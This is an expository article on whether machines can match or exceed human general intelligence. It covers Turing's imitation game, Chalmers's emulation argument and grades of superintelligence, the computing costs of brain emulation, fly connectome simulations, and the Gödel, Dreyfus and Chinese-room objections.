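# Whether Machines Can Have Human-Level General Intelligence, and Whether They Can Exceed It

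## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human-level AI is an artificial system at least as capable as an average person across the range of mental tasks that people do. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether anyone could build one, and a few now argue that somebody already has. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the question its modern form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. The disagreement is now mainly about whether silicon can do what a brain does, whether intelligence is one general capacity or a bundle of separate ones, and whether the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight is a reason to expect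 machines to surpass it.

Much of the debate now uses the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can work wherever a person's intelligence would otherwise be required. Many other definitions have followed, and most describe AI that is both broad and capable, measured against human abilities.

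### Matching people, being general, going beyond people

Gubrud's phrase combines three claims. Rivaling the brain means matching human performance, reasoning with general knowledge means performing across many kinds of task, and surpassing the brain means going beyond what people can do. People arguing about AGI often shift from one claim to another, which leads to mistakes because each can be true where another is false.

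The chess program Stockfish beats every living player but can do nothing else. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to grade AI systems that accommodates such programs by scoring performance and generality separately. Its grid, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reprints, has a category called "Superhuman Narrow AI" that includes Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

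A system can also be general but mediocre. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the scale that Morris and colleagues use. An "Emerging" system has broad but inconsistent abilities, about equal to an unskilled person's, while a "Competent" one must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that apes presumably have general intelligence, despite being bad at spelling.

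People are the standard example of general intelligence, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. They argue that evolution fitted people to the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people mistake this range of tasks for the full range because they cannot see outside it. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, yet a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a machine could match people at everything they do and still be a specialist. That conclusion requires a demanding sense of "general", and much of the later argument is about whether to accept that sense.

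In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains how machines could match human intelligence without exceeding it. Whether human-level AI leads to something more intelligent depends on whether the method that produced it is *extendible*, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation, a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, has the same limitation, because past a certain point, copying an average brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers expects that emulations would still help researchers find another method that is extendible. He also considers whether humans are already at a limit of intelligence,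 or at a local peak with no easy path upward, but thinks this unlikely.

If intelligence lies on a single scale, a machine above the human level has passed through that level, but it need not have resembled a human on the way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far outdo people at some things and fall well short at others. They conclude that AI may acquire a very broad range of abilities without passing through a humanlike phase. Someone who waits for a machine with a humanlike profile of strengths and weaknesses before worrying about anything stronger could wait too long.

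### Chalmers's three grades

Chalmers uses *AI* for artificial intelligence at least as great as an average human's, *AI+* for intelligence greater than the most intelligent human's, and *AI++* for intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. AI++ is more often called superintelligence. Everyone from the average adult to the greatest mathematician alive falls between the thresholds for AI and AI+, so a machine with the all-round abilities of a good professor would be AI but well short of AI+.

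Chalmers uses these grades to break one large prediction into steps that a critic can attack separately. He claims that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. The last step comes from Good, who argued that a machine better than people at everything is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one better than itself, and so on. A critic can accept the first step and reject the second by denying that the method used to build AI can be extended to build AI+. Another critic might accept the first two steps but reject the third, holding that improvements shrink with each generation until they stop.

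The scheme relies on two conventions. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, so an emulated brain that ran a thousand times faster than the original, with nothing else changed, would not be more intelligent. He also initially assumes that some measure assigns every system an intelligence value. Without one, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no definite meaning for a machine that excels at algebra but miscounts the chairs in a photograph. Chalmers recognizes this problem and later reformulates the argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming skill.

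Researchers also differ on which humans to compare machines with. Chalmers uses the average human, Morris and colleagues use skilled adults, and Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The same machine could therefore meet Chalmers's standard but fail the one Morris and colleagues use.

### Why the question is about behaviour

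None of this settles what counts as intelligence in a machine. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion, because answering it by the ordinary use of the words would require an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Because the messages are typed, the players' looks, voice and strength don't affect the result.

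The game tests how closely a machine resembles a person, which is narrower than testing its ability. Turing saw that speed and accuracy at arithmetic would reveal a machine, so a well-programmed one would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and gets an answer that is off by 100. Such a test cannot show that a machine exceeds human ability. Failing it also proves little because, as Turing conceded, a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well.

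Chalmers stipulates, for the purposes of his argument, that intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour and behavioural dispositions, without requiring a machine to pass as human. He understands behaviour as the physical outputs a system produces. Dispositions include what a system *would* do if someone asked it something else, so mere playback is not enough. In Turing's example, a machine that contains a recording of a sonnet produces the right sounds but cannot explain why "a spring day" would not scan in the first line. Any actual test samples only a few of a system's dispositions, so two people can share this definition and still disagree about what a high score proves.

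The stipulation leaves out consciousness, understanding, and whatever makes a thought be about something. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a machine could emulate a brain and still lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they felt anything. Turing faced an earlier version of the complaint from Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, by that standard, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought his question about machines could be answered without solving that mystery first. Goldfeder and colleagues leave inner experience aside because it offers engineers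 no test that a system could fail.

Readers who think that understanding is part of the meaning of "intelligence" will feel that this changes the subject. They may be right about the word, but their objection does not identify anything the machine could not do. Consciousness matters to the argument only if some ability depends on it, as it would if nonphysical processes steered the brain and no machine could copy them. Chalmers sees little evidence for that view, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

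### One procedure in three materials

Philosophers call the material in which a process runs its *substrate*. A brain's substrate is neurons, and a computer's is silicon chips. A system's *functional organisation* is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, described without reference to what they are made of.

When adding 47 and 38, the units digits 7 and 8 make 15, which gives 5 in the units column and a carry of 1. In the tens column, 4, 3 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 85. In general, each column has two digits *a* and *b* and an incoming carry *c*. The column's digit in the answer is the remainder when *a* + *b* + *c* is divided by 10, and the carry to the next column is 1 if the total is 10 or more.

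On an abacus, each rod is a column and the positions of the beads are the digits. When a rod reaches ten, the user clears ten from it and pushes up one on the next rod. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet pulls shut. In a relay adder, the digits are open or closed contacts, and the carry is a current that runs to the coils of the next column. In a chip, the digits are high or low voltages, and transistors do the switching. Relays and transistors usually count in twos, so a column overflows at 2 instead of 10, which changes only one number in the rule. The sum comes to 85 in all three devices, even though wood, iron and silicon have very little in common.

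*Multiple realisation* is the thesis that one functional organisation can exist in different substrates, as this one does. Turing argued that electricity "cannot be of theoretical importance" to digital computers, because they are all in a sense equivalent, given enough storage and time, and Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century, was to use wheels and cards without electricity. But Turing estimated that the engine would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester computer, itself one of the slower machines of his own day, so a substrate that is adequate in principle may be too slow to be useful in practice.

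Two systems can also produce the same sums without being organised in the same way. A machine could get from 47 + 38 to 85 by starting at 47 and adding one 38 times. The neuroscientist David Marr used a cash register to distinguish three levels of analysis. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarises them as the theory of addition, the procedure of starting with the least significant digits and carrying, and the wires and transistors. Behavioural matching concerns only the output, so an engineer might achieve it by copying the brain's organisation into silicon or by using a procedure that no brain has ever used.

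Philosophers arrived at the idea of multiple realisation by thinking about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts Hilary Putnam's 1967 argument that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems probably differ too much for pain to be any single physical-chemical state. The argument supported functionalism, the view that a mental state's causes and effects make it the kind of state it is, much as catching mice makes something a mousetrap. Pain is an awkward example here, because someone might doubt that silicon could feel pain but accept that it could remember. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which is closer to an ability. People remember using the hippocampus and bees using structures called mushroom bodies, which are very different kinds of tissue. Polger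 and others also question how common such cases are. Devices made of different materials can easily do the same addition, but it takes further argument to show that they could as easily do what a brain does.

### Who holds what

Turing and Chalmers both think that silicon could suffice. Chalmers's main argument, the emulation argument, is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, to argue against any such conclusion. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus denied that any computational machine could emulate human thought, though Chalmers notes that both leave room for other kinds of artificial system, which in Penrose's case would exploit quantum processes. Searle and Block, who are often listed with these critics, doubt that an emulation would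 have a mind. This is not an objection on the behavioural reading, because an emulation could lack a mind and still do everything a person can do.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes two views of what intelligence is. Realists hold that it is a single capacity that different systems have to different degrees, and Oldenburg and colleagues cite Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and François Chollet as examples. Pluralists hold that it is many capacities with no common measure. Howard Gardner, who proposed a theory of multiple intelligences, is a pluralist, and so, in substance, are Chilson and Schwitzgebel. The two views are the ends of a spectrum, and researchers seldom say where they stand, but their position shows in how they interpret results. When larger models improve at many tasks together,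 a realist sees one capacity growing, while a pluralist sees separate gains.

Deciding whether computers can be intelligent does not settle whether intelligence is a single, general capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that intelligence has no single scale, but they expect machines to outdo people in many areas. One could also consistently believe that intelligence is a single capacity and that no computer will ever have it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are already generally intelligent by the standard people apply to one another. In their view, critics who demand perfection or revolutionary discoveries are asking for something other than general intelligence. "The debate often conflates general intelligence with superintelligence," Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the paper for the University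 of California.

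## The case that a brain's organisation can run on silicon

One way to build a machine with human-level intelligence would be to copy a human brain. Chalmers's emulation argument has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and the emulation will be AI. He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it.

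In this argument, a machine is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Calling the brain a machine doesn't imply that it runs a program. Chalmers supports the premise by arguing that every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and that nothing in biology or physics suggests the brain is an exception. To reject the premise, an opponent has to claim that something nonmechanical changes what the brain does. A soul that merely accompanied the brain's activity wouldn't contradict the premise, because the neurons would send the same signals with or without it.

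Chalmers supports the second premise partly with an argument from physics. A computer can in principle simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a machine consists of such processes, so a computer can in principle simulate any machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. The argument from physics is not enough to establish the premise, because simulating every molecule in a brain would take far more computing power than anyone could assemble. People will be able to emulate brains only if a much coarser simulation is good enough.

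Someone who rejects the second premise can claim that the brain does something no computer can calculate, as Penrose does, or that brains are too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Arkady Plotnitsky made the argument from complexity in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. In his reply, Chalmers allowed the rest of this century for simulating cells, their connections and the way those connections change, another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that such "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science".

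The third premise is true almost by definition for anyone who measures intelligence by behaviour, because an emulation would solve problems and hold conversations much as a person does. Searle and Block reject that measure. Francis Heylighen, another contributor to the symposium, worried that AI would leave out the body, on which human intelligence depends. Chalmers replied that engineers could give the emulation a robot body or simulate a body and its environment, which would take more resources but wouldn't change the argument.

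Copying a brain is attractive because it doesn't require understanding intelligence. Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than people would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that brute-force copying could produce human-level AI, and researchers could then work out the theory by experimenting on the copy.

### What it takes for silicon to have a brain's organisation

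Chalmers argues that some properties depend only on a system's functional organisation, and that a simulation with the same organisation shares them. Being a computer is such a property, so a simulated computer really does compute. Being wet depends on more than organisation, which is why a computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet. A computer that simulates a brain could therefore do what a brain does if the brain's abilities depend only on its organisation.

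A simple model of the neuron helps to show what "the same organisation" means. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, use it to simulate the nervous system of a fruit fly. Two quantities describe each neuron at any moment: its voltage *v* and the input *g* that it is receiving from other neurons. They change according to two equations:

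τₘ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

τₛ d*g*/d*t* = −*g*

In the first equation, the voltage *v* drifts back towards its resting value *v*₀ (−52 millivolts) while the input *g* pushes it away. In the second, the input fades. The constants τₘ (20 milliseconds) and τₛ (5 milliseconds) determine how fast these changes happen. When *v* rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and both *v* and *g* reset. A firing neuron changes *g* in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them, upwards if the connection is excitatory and downwards if it is inhibitory. Solving the equations shows that a resting neuron will fire if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver their signals at once.

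In a living fly, *v* is a voltage across a cell membrane, while in a chip it is a number that transistors store as a row of high and low voltages. The chip instantiates the neuron's organisation if there is a mapping, *f*, from the chip's physical states to pairs (*v*, *g*) that preserves which state causes which. This means that whenever physical state *p* causes the chip to enter state *p*′, the equations must take *f*(*p*) to *f*(*p*′). For a whole network, the mapping gives one pair per neuron.

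This condition covers every state the chip could be in, including those it never enters. A film of a brain's activity goes through the right sequence of states but fails the condition because, like Turing's recorded sonnet, it is only playback, and no frame causes the next. A chip that meets the condition would respond to new input as the neurons would have, and if its output drove a voice or a pair of hands, it would say and do the same things.

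### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers describes a thought experiment in which silicon gradually replaces a living brain. He uses it to argue about consciousness, but it bears more directly on performance.

In one thought experiment, a tiny device attaches to a neuron in a woman's brain. It learns how the neuron responds to its inputs and which cells it connects to. Once the device can predict the neuron's behaviour well enough, it takes the neuron's place. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals at the same times as before, so they respond in the same way, and so do the cells they signal to, all the way to her muscles. Her behaviour therefore doesn't change, even if she is in the middle of a sentence. Another device can then replace a second neuron in the same way, because the first replacement changed none of the signals that reach it. After some 86 billion replacements,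 she has no neurons left but behaves as she would have with them, and can still do any algebra she could do before.

Someone who thinks that a silicon brain would perform worse has to say at which step performance drops. It can drop only if some replacement sends a signal that the original neuron would not have sent, and the thought experiment assumes that none does. The objector therefore has to argue that no silicon device could copy every effect a neuron has on its neighbours.

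The thought experiment doesn't answer that objection, because it assumes that the copying succeeds. Neurons do more than fire. Some pass current directly to one another through contacts called gap junctions. Many release chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave, and their connections grow and shrink with experience. A device that reproduced only the firing could fail even if silicon were a suitable material. Chalmers allows for this by requiring replacements for the non-neural parts and for the parts inside neurons, wherever these matter. He has therefore shown only that if silicon can reproduce what each relevant part does, the copy will have the whole brain's abilities, and nothing further about living tissue is needed to explain them.

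### How much detail a copy needs

The replaced part can be any size. Chalmers mentions both neurons and whole brain areas, and an engineer could swap an area for a circuit with the same inputs and outputs but different internal workings. A copy could therefore model populations of neurons, single neurons, or the branches and molecules within each neuron.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that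 it was missing.

That example sets a high standard because it involves copying a particular person, whereas human-level AI needs only the abilities of some person. An error that changed the person's memories would make the copy a failure, but it might still be just as capable. Nobody knows how much this lowers the requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, hormones, signalling chemicals and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) among the things that may or may not matter, and they call the question strictly empirical.

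Experiments on simulated flies have begun to provide some evidence. A connectome is a map of every neuron and synapse in a nervous system. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the connectomes of one female and one male fruit fly as networks of about 160,000 neurons each, then scrambled the networks in several ways to see which functions survived.

Sugar on a fly's mouthparts makes it extend its proboscis, and one motor neuron drives much of the movement. That neuron kept responding when Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections among neurons of the same type. It went nearly or completely silent when every connection stayed in place but the numbers of synapses were shuffled. The response therefore depended on the type of each partner and the strength of the link, but not on which individual neuron the partner was. A reflex that makes a leg resist being pushed did depend, in most versions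 of the test, on exactly which neurons connected to which. With only five scrambled networks of each kind, any single comparison is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that the right level of detail may differ from one ability to another, even within a fly.

### The cost of running one brain

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends largely on the level of detail. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) give figures for simulating one neuron in real time, taken from a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. The simplest models need about 1,000 arithmetical operations per second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents that produce each spike, needs 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000. Modelling groups of neurons together needs 100 to 1,000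 times fewer operations per neuron than the simplest models.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025). At 1,000 operations per second per neuron, the whole brain comes to roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 1.2 million per neuron, it comes to roughly 10¹⁷. In June 2026, the fastest machine in the TOP500 (2026) ranking of the world's supercomputers was China's LineShine, with a measured speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

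| What the copy tracks | Operations per second, whole brain | LineShine compared with a living brain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | millions of times faster |
| Single neurons, simplest model | about 10¹⁴ | about 25,000 times faster |
| Single neurons, Hodgkin-Huxley | about 10¹⁷ | about 20 times faster |
| Neurons in many compartments | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | about 50 to 500 times slower |

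When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest computer ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second, which was enough for the simplest model but about ten times too slow for Hodgkin-Huxley. On these figures, computing speed is no longer an obstacle unless a copy of the brain has to simulate processes inside the neuron.

Besides doing the arithmetic, a simulation has to carry each neuron's signals to thousands of others. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than raw speed does. They estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, or one to two terabytes for the whole brain. A single leading graphics chip could do the calculations for a mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

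LineShine's top ranking also overstates its speed for this kind of work. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it reached 22 petaflops, a hundredth of its headline speed, on a second benchmark that depends much more on moving data through memory. At that rate, a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of a brain would run about five times slower than a living brain.

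A recent simulation of the mouse cortex gives an idea of how much computation detailed models need in practice. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle modelled almost ten million neurons, each divided into compartments, with 26 billion synapses. They used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations per second, according to GeekWire (2025). *Simulation of How Brain Works* (Liarokapis, 2025) reports that one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. A human brain has about 8,600 times as many neurons, so if the time grew in proportion, Fugaku would need about three days to simulate each second. If the team used the whole machine at its rated speed, the simulation needed at least a hundred times more computation per neuron than Shulman and Bostrom's figure for compartments, although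 programs seldom reach that speed. The table's estimates for the more detailed models may therefore be too low.

### How far emulation has got

The speed of a simulated brain doesn't show whether it does what the real one does. Results on that question are much more modest, even for very small animals.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete connectomes for it since then. Models that combine the wiring with a simulated body now reproduce particular behaviours, but no model reproduces all of the worm's behaviour. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at building a brain model up from molecules and cells. This is difficult partly because signals in the living worm don't travel as the wiring alone would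 predict. Researchers have also recorded only about half of its neurons at once, so they have little to check a complete model against.

Fruit flies have provided the most informative tests. Minnick and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. They took the settings for each neuron from an earlier model and adjusted none of them, so that the network's behaviour would come from its wiring. They first stimulated 15 pathways whose role in the living fly biologists already knew, and seven behaved as expected. For example, sugar activated the neuron that extends the proboscis, and bitter tastes suppressed that neuron.

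Some of the failures had clear causes. In a living fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump through gap junctions. The connectome doesn't record these, so the simulated giant fibre could not drive the jump muscle's motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand. In the simulation, each odour also activated 68% of a group of cells, compared with only 5 to 10% in a real fly. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength brought the figure close to normal.

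Minnick and colleagues then put the network in a simulated body, where it reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas, compared with 18% for a network with scrambled wiring. Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and traced the navigation to a rule that Minnick and colleagues had written by hand. The rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the body accordingly. The network supplied only a single number, which set how strongly the odour attracted the fly. With the rule switched off, the rebuilt fly found no more sources than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed, scrambled networks navigated as well as the intact one. Minnick and colleagues had acknowledged that their tests did not show the network computing the turn, but their result does show that the wiring can produce a suitable number.

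Muñoz Arias's own flies extended the proboscis to sugar and resisted pushes to their legs. The leg reflex still worked in 39 of 40 tests with different artificial muscles and motors. The male network also signalled a take-off when a dark disc loomed on one side. But neither fly could stand or walk on six legs, and in free flight both tipped over within a quarter of a second. A separately trained flight controller could keep the body airborne, and the fly's network could then steer it.

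These failures don't show that silicon is the wrong material. Living flies have this wiring and can walk, so the models must leave out something or get it wrong. Muñoz Arias suggests several possible causes, including inaccurate synapse strengths, missing gap junctions and signalling chemicals, and errors in the simulated body. The repairs by Minnick and colleagues suggest that researchers can fix at least some omissions one at a time. Hardware is not the problem at this scale, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons running on a single reprogrammable chip. Still, the results count against the hope that a wiring diagram plus a generic neuron would be enough, and they leave open how many other details are necessary.

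Training can hide such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into a controller for the whole body, but successful movement in a trained system is poor evidence of emulation. Another group connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly, evidently because the training supplied what the worm's wiring could not.

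The mouse simulation on Fugaku is larger than any of these but is a weaker test. The Allen Institute describes it as showing currents and voltages changing throughout a cortex in a resting state, so there is no behaviour to compare with a mouse's. Its wiring also isn't a copy of any individual mouse's. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre, and the modellers had to infer the remaining connections from databases of cell types and pathways. The largest such piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

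*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) identifies better experimental data as the main need for brain emulation, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

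A map of a dead brain also leaves out how its neurons behaved when it was alive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will be able to record every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying what is learned to larger brains. The plan depends on the worm, fish and fly models succeeding first.

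### Why this is not a forecast

Chalmers's second premise is a prediction about what people will manage to do, and slow progress with worms is evidence against an early date. The claim that silicon *could* have a brain's abilities requires only that some arrangement of silicon could have the right organisation, whether or not anybody ever scans a brain to find it. The fly results would threaten that claim only if what is missing is something silicon cannot reproduce, and gap junctions and synaptic strengths seem unlikely to be beyond it.

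Chalmers says his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". He lists artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as alternatives to emulation, and doubts only the last. He relies mainly on emulation because he thinks it is a more secure argument that human-level AI is possible than his other one, that evolution has already produced such intelligence. Emulation is a less natural choice as an engineering plan, because copying a brain more accurately would not by itself produce intelligence beyond the human level.

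Engineers used machine learning rather than brain emulation to build the language models that Chen and colleagues regard as generally intelligent, so they did not need a map of anyone's brain. If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI arrived before anyone had finished emulating a worm with 302 neurons.

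## The case that silicon cannot match the brain, or will not in practice

Every premise of the emulation argument has its critics. Lucas denies that a person is a machine, Penrose and Dreyfus deny that a computer could emulate one, and Searle and Block deny that the emulation would think. More recent critics tend to accept that human-level AI is possible in principle but argue that nobody will have the time or electricity to build it. These practical objections have held up better than the philosophical ones.

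### Gödel's theorem

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose later developed it at book length. It concerns *formal systems*, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof so explicit that a machine could apply them. Let F be a formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. The argument then runs as follows:

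1. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write an arithmetical sentence, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove it.
2. If F proved G, then F could also verify that this proof existed, and so prove that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore does not prove G.
3. Since F does not prove G, G is true.
4. Suppose that a mathematician can establish exactly those truths of arithmetic that a machine running F can prove.
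5. She can follow steps 1 to 3 and see that G is true, but the machine cannot prove G.
6. She is therefore not that machine. Since F could be any consistent system, she is not a machine at all.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound mathematics. Step 5 is the weak point, because the mathematician can assert G only if she knows that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent, then G is true*, and F can prove that too. Since F captures all of her arithmetical reasoning, by step 4, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent to outdo the machine. Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960.

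People can't reliably judge whether a formal system is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a formal foundation for arithmetic, and believed it was consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902. A system that captured everything a mathematician can work out would be far more complicated than Frege's, and she would probably never see it written down. Lucas answered that an inconsistent machine would prove any statement at all, which people plainly don't do. But people who run into a contradiction stop and look for the mistake, and a programmer could make a machine do the same.

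In his 1994 version of the argument, Penrose assumed that mathematicians know their reasoning is sound, and derived a contradiction by also assuming that they are machines. Chalmers argued in a 1995 paper that the first assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. If so, we can't use the contradiction to determine whether mathematicians are machines.

Chalmers has another reply, which works even if Penrose is right about Gödel. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that it is a physical mechanism. Engineers could then build a device that used the same processes, and the emulation argument does not require that device to be a computer. This reply defends the possibility of human-level AI, but not on ordinary silicon chips, because if Penrose is right, a digital computer would fall short of a person however fast it ran.

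The computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord argued that people can do things that no Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer, can do, and that a system at the Turing level could never create one above it. Chalmers replied that the second claim is true only of a computer confined to its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that could observe and manipulate its surroundings might direct the assembly of a device that exploited uncomputable physics. He also saw little reason to think that people are above the Turing level. If they are not, mice, apes and Einstein all fall within it, so that level leaves plenty of room for differences in intelligence.

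The Gödel argument is also narrow. It concerns one kind of sentence that a given machine could not prove, and does not show that the machine couldn't drive, translate or do most mathematics. Machines now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so if people have the kind of advantage Lucas described, it is hard to see in mathematical practice.

### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus criticized the AI of his day, which stored facts as symbols and applied explicit rules to them. He argued that human skill mostly doesn't work that way. A driver who tried to follow the rule "keep a safe distance" would have to know what counts as safe on ice. A second rule could cover ice, but the driver would then have to judge whether the shine on the road was ice or water, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their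 bodies, habits and purposes make the relevant features of a situation stand out.

Even if thinking is not rule-following, a computer that only follows rules might still be able to emulate it, because the rules in an emulation would be about neurons. The simulated fruit fly in the last section follows equations for voltages, and none of them has a term for sugar or looming discs. An emulated driver would likewise contain no rule about braking, and would respond to an icy road the way the original driver's neurons did.

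Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that relies on processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a neural network. Engineers have since largely replaced handwritten rules for language and vision with trained networks. Dreyfus was right about many of the flaws in the programs of the 1960s, but his criticism has little force against machines that work differently.

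### Performance without a mind

In Searle's best-known example, from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters and passes out the shapes the book prescribes, and the people outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running a program would not understand it either. He thought emulating a brain would also fail to produce understanding, even if the man opened and closed the valves of a network of water pipes arranged like the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain.

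In 1981, Block imagined a machine with even less internal processing, which stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length and looks up each of its replies. Nobody could build it, because a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, and even the small fraction that make sense would vastly outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. But Block's argument that intelligent behaviour can exist without intelligence only requires the machine to be conceivable.

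Both examples assume perfect performance, so they do not challenge the third premise if intelligence is measured by behaviour. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes producing genuine thought in computers from getting them to do what people can do only by thinking. Searle and Block do not dispute that the second is possible. Olson adds that if programming a computer could produce thought, it is unclear whether the thinker would be the hardware, the program or something else, though the answer would not affect what the computer could do.

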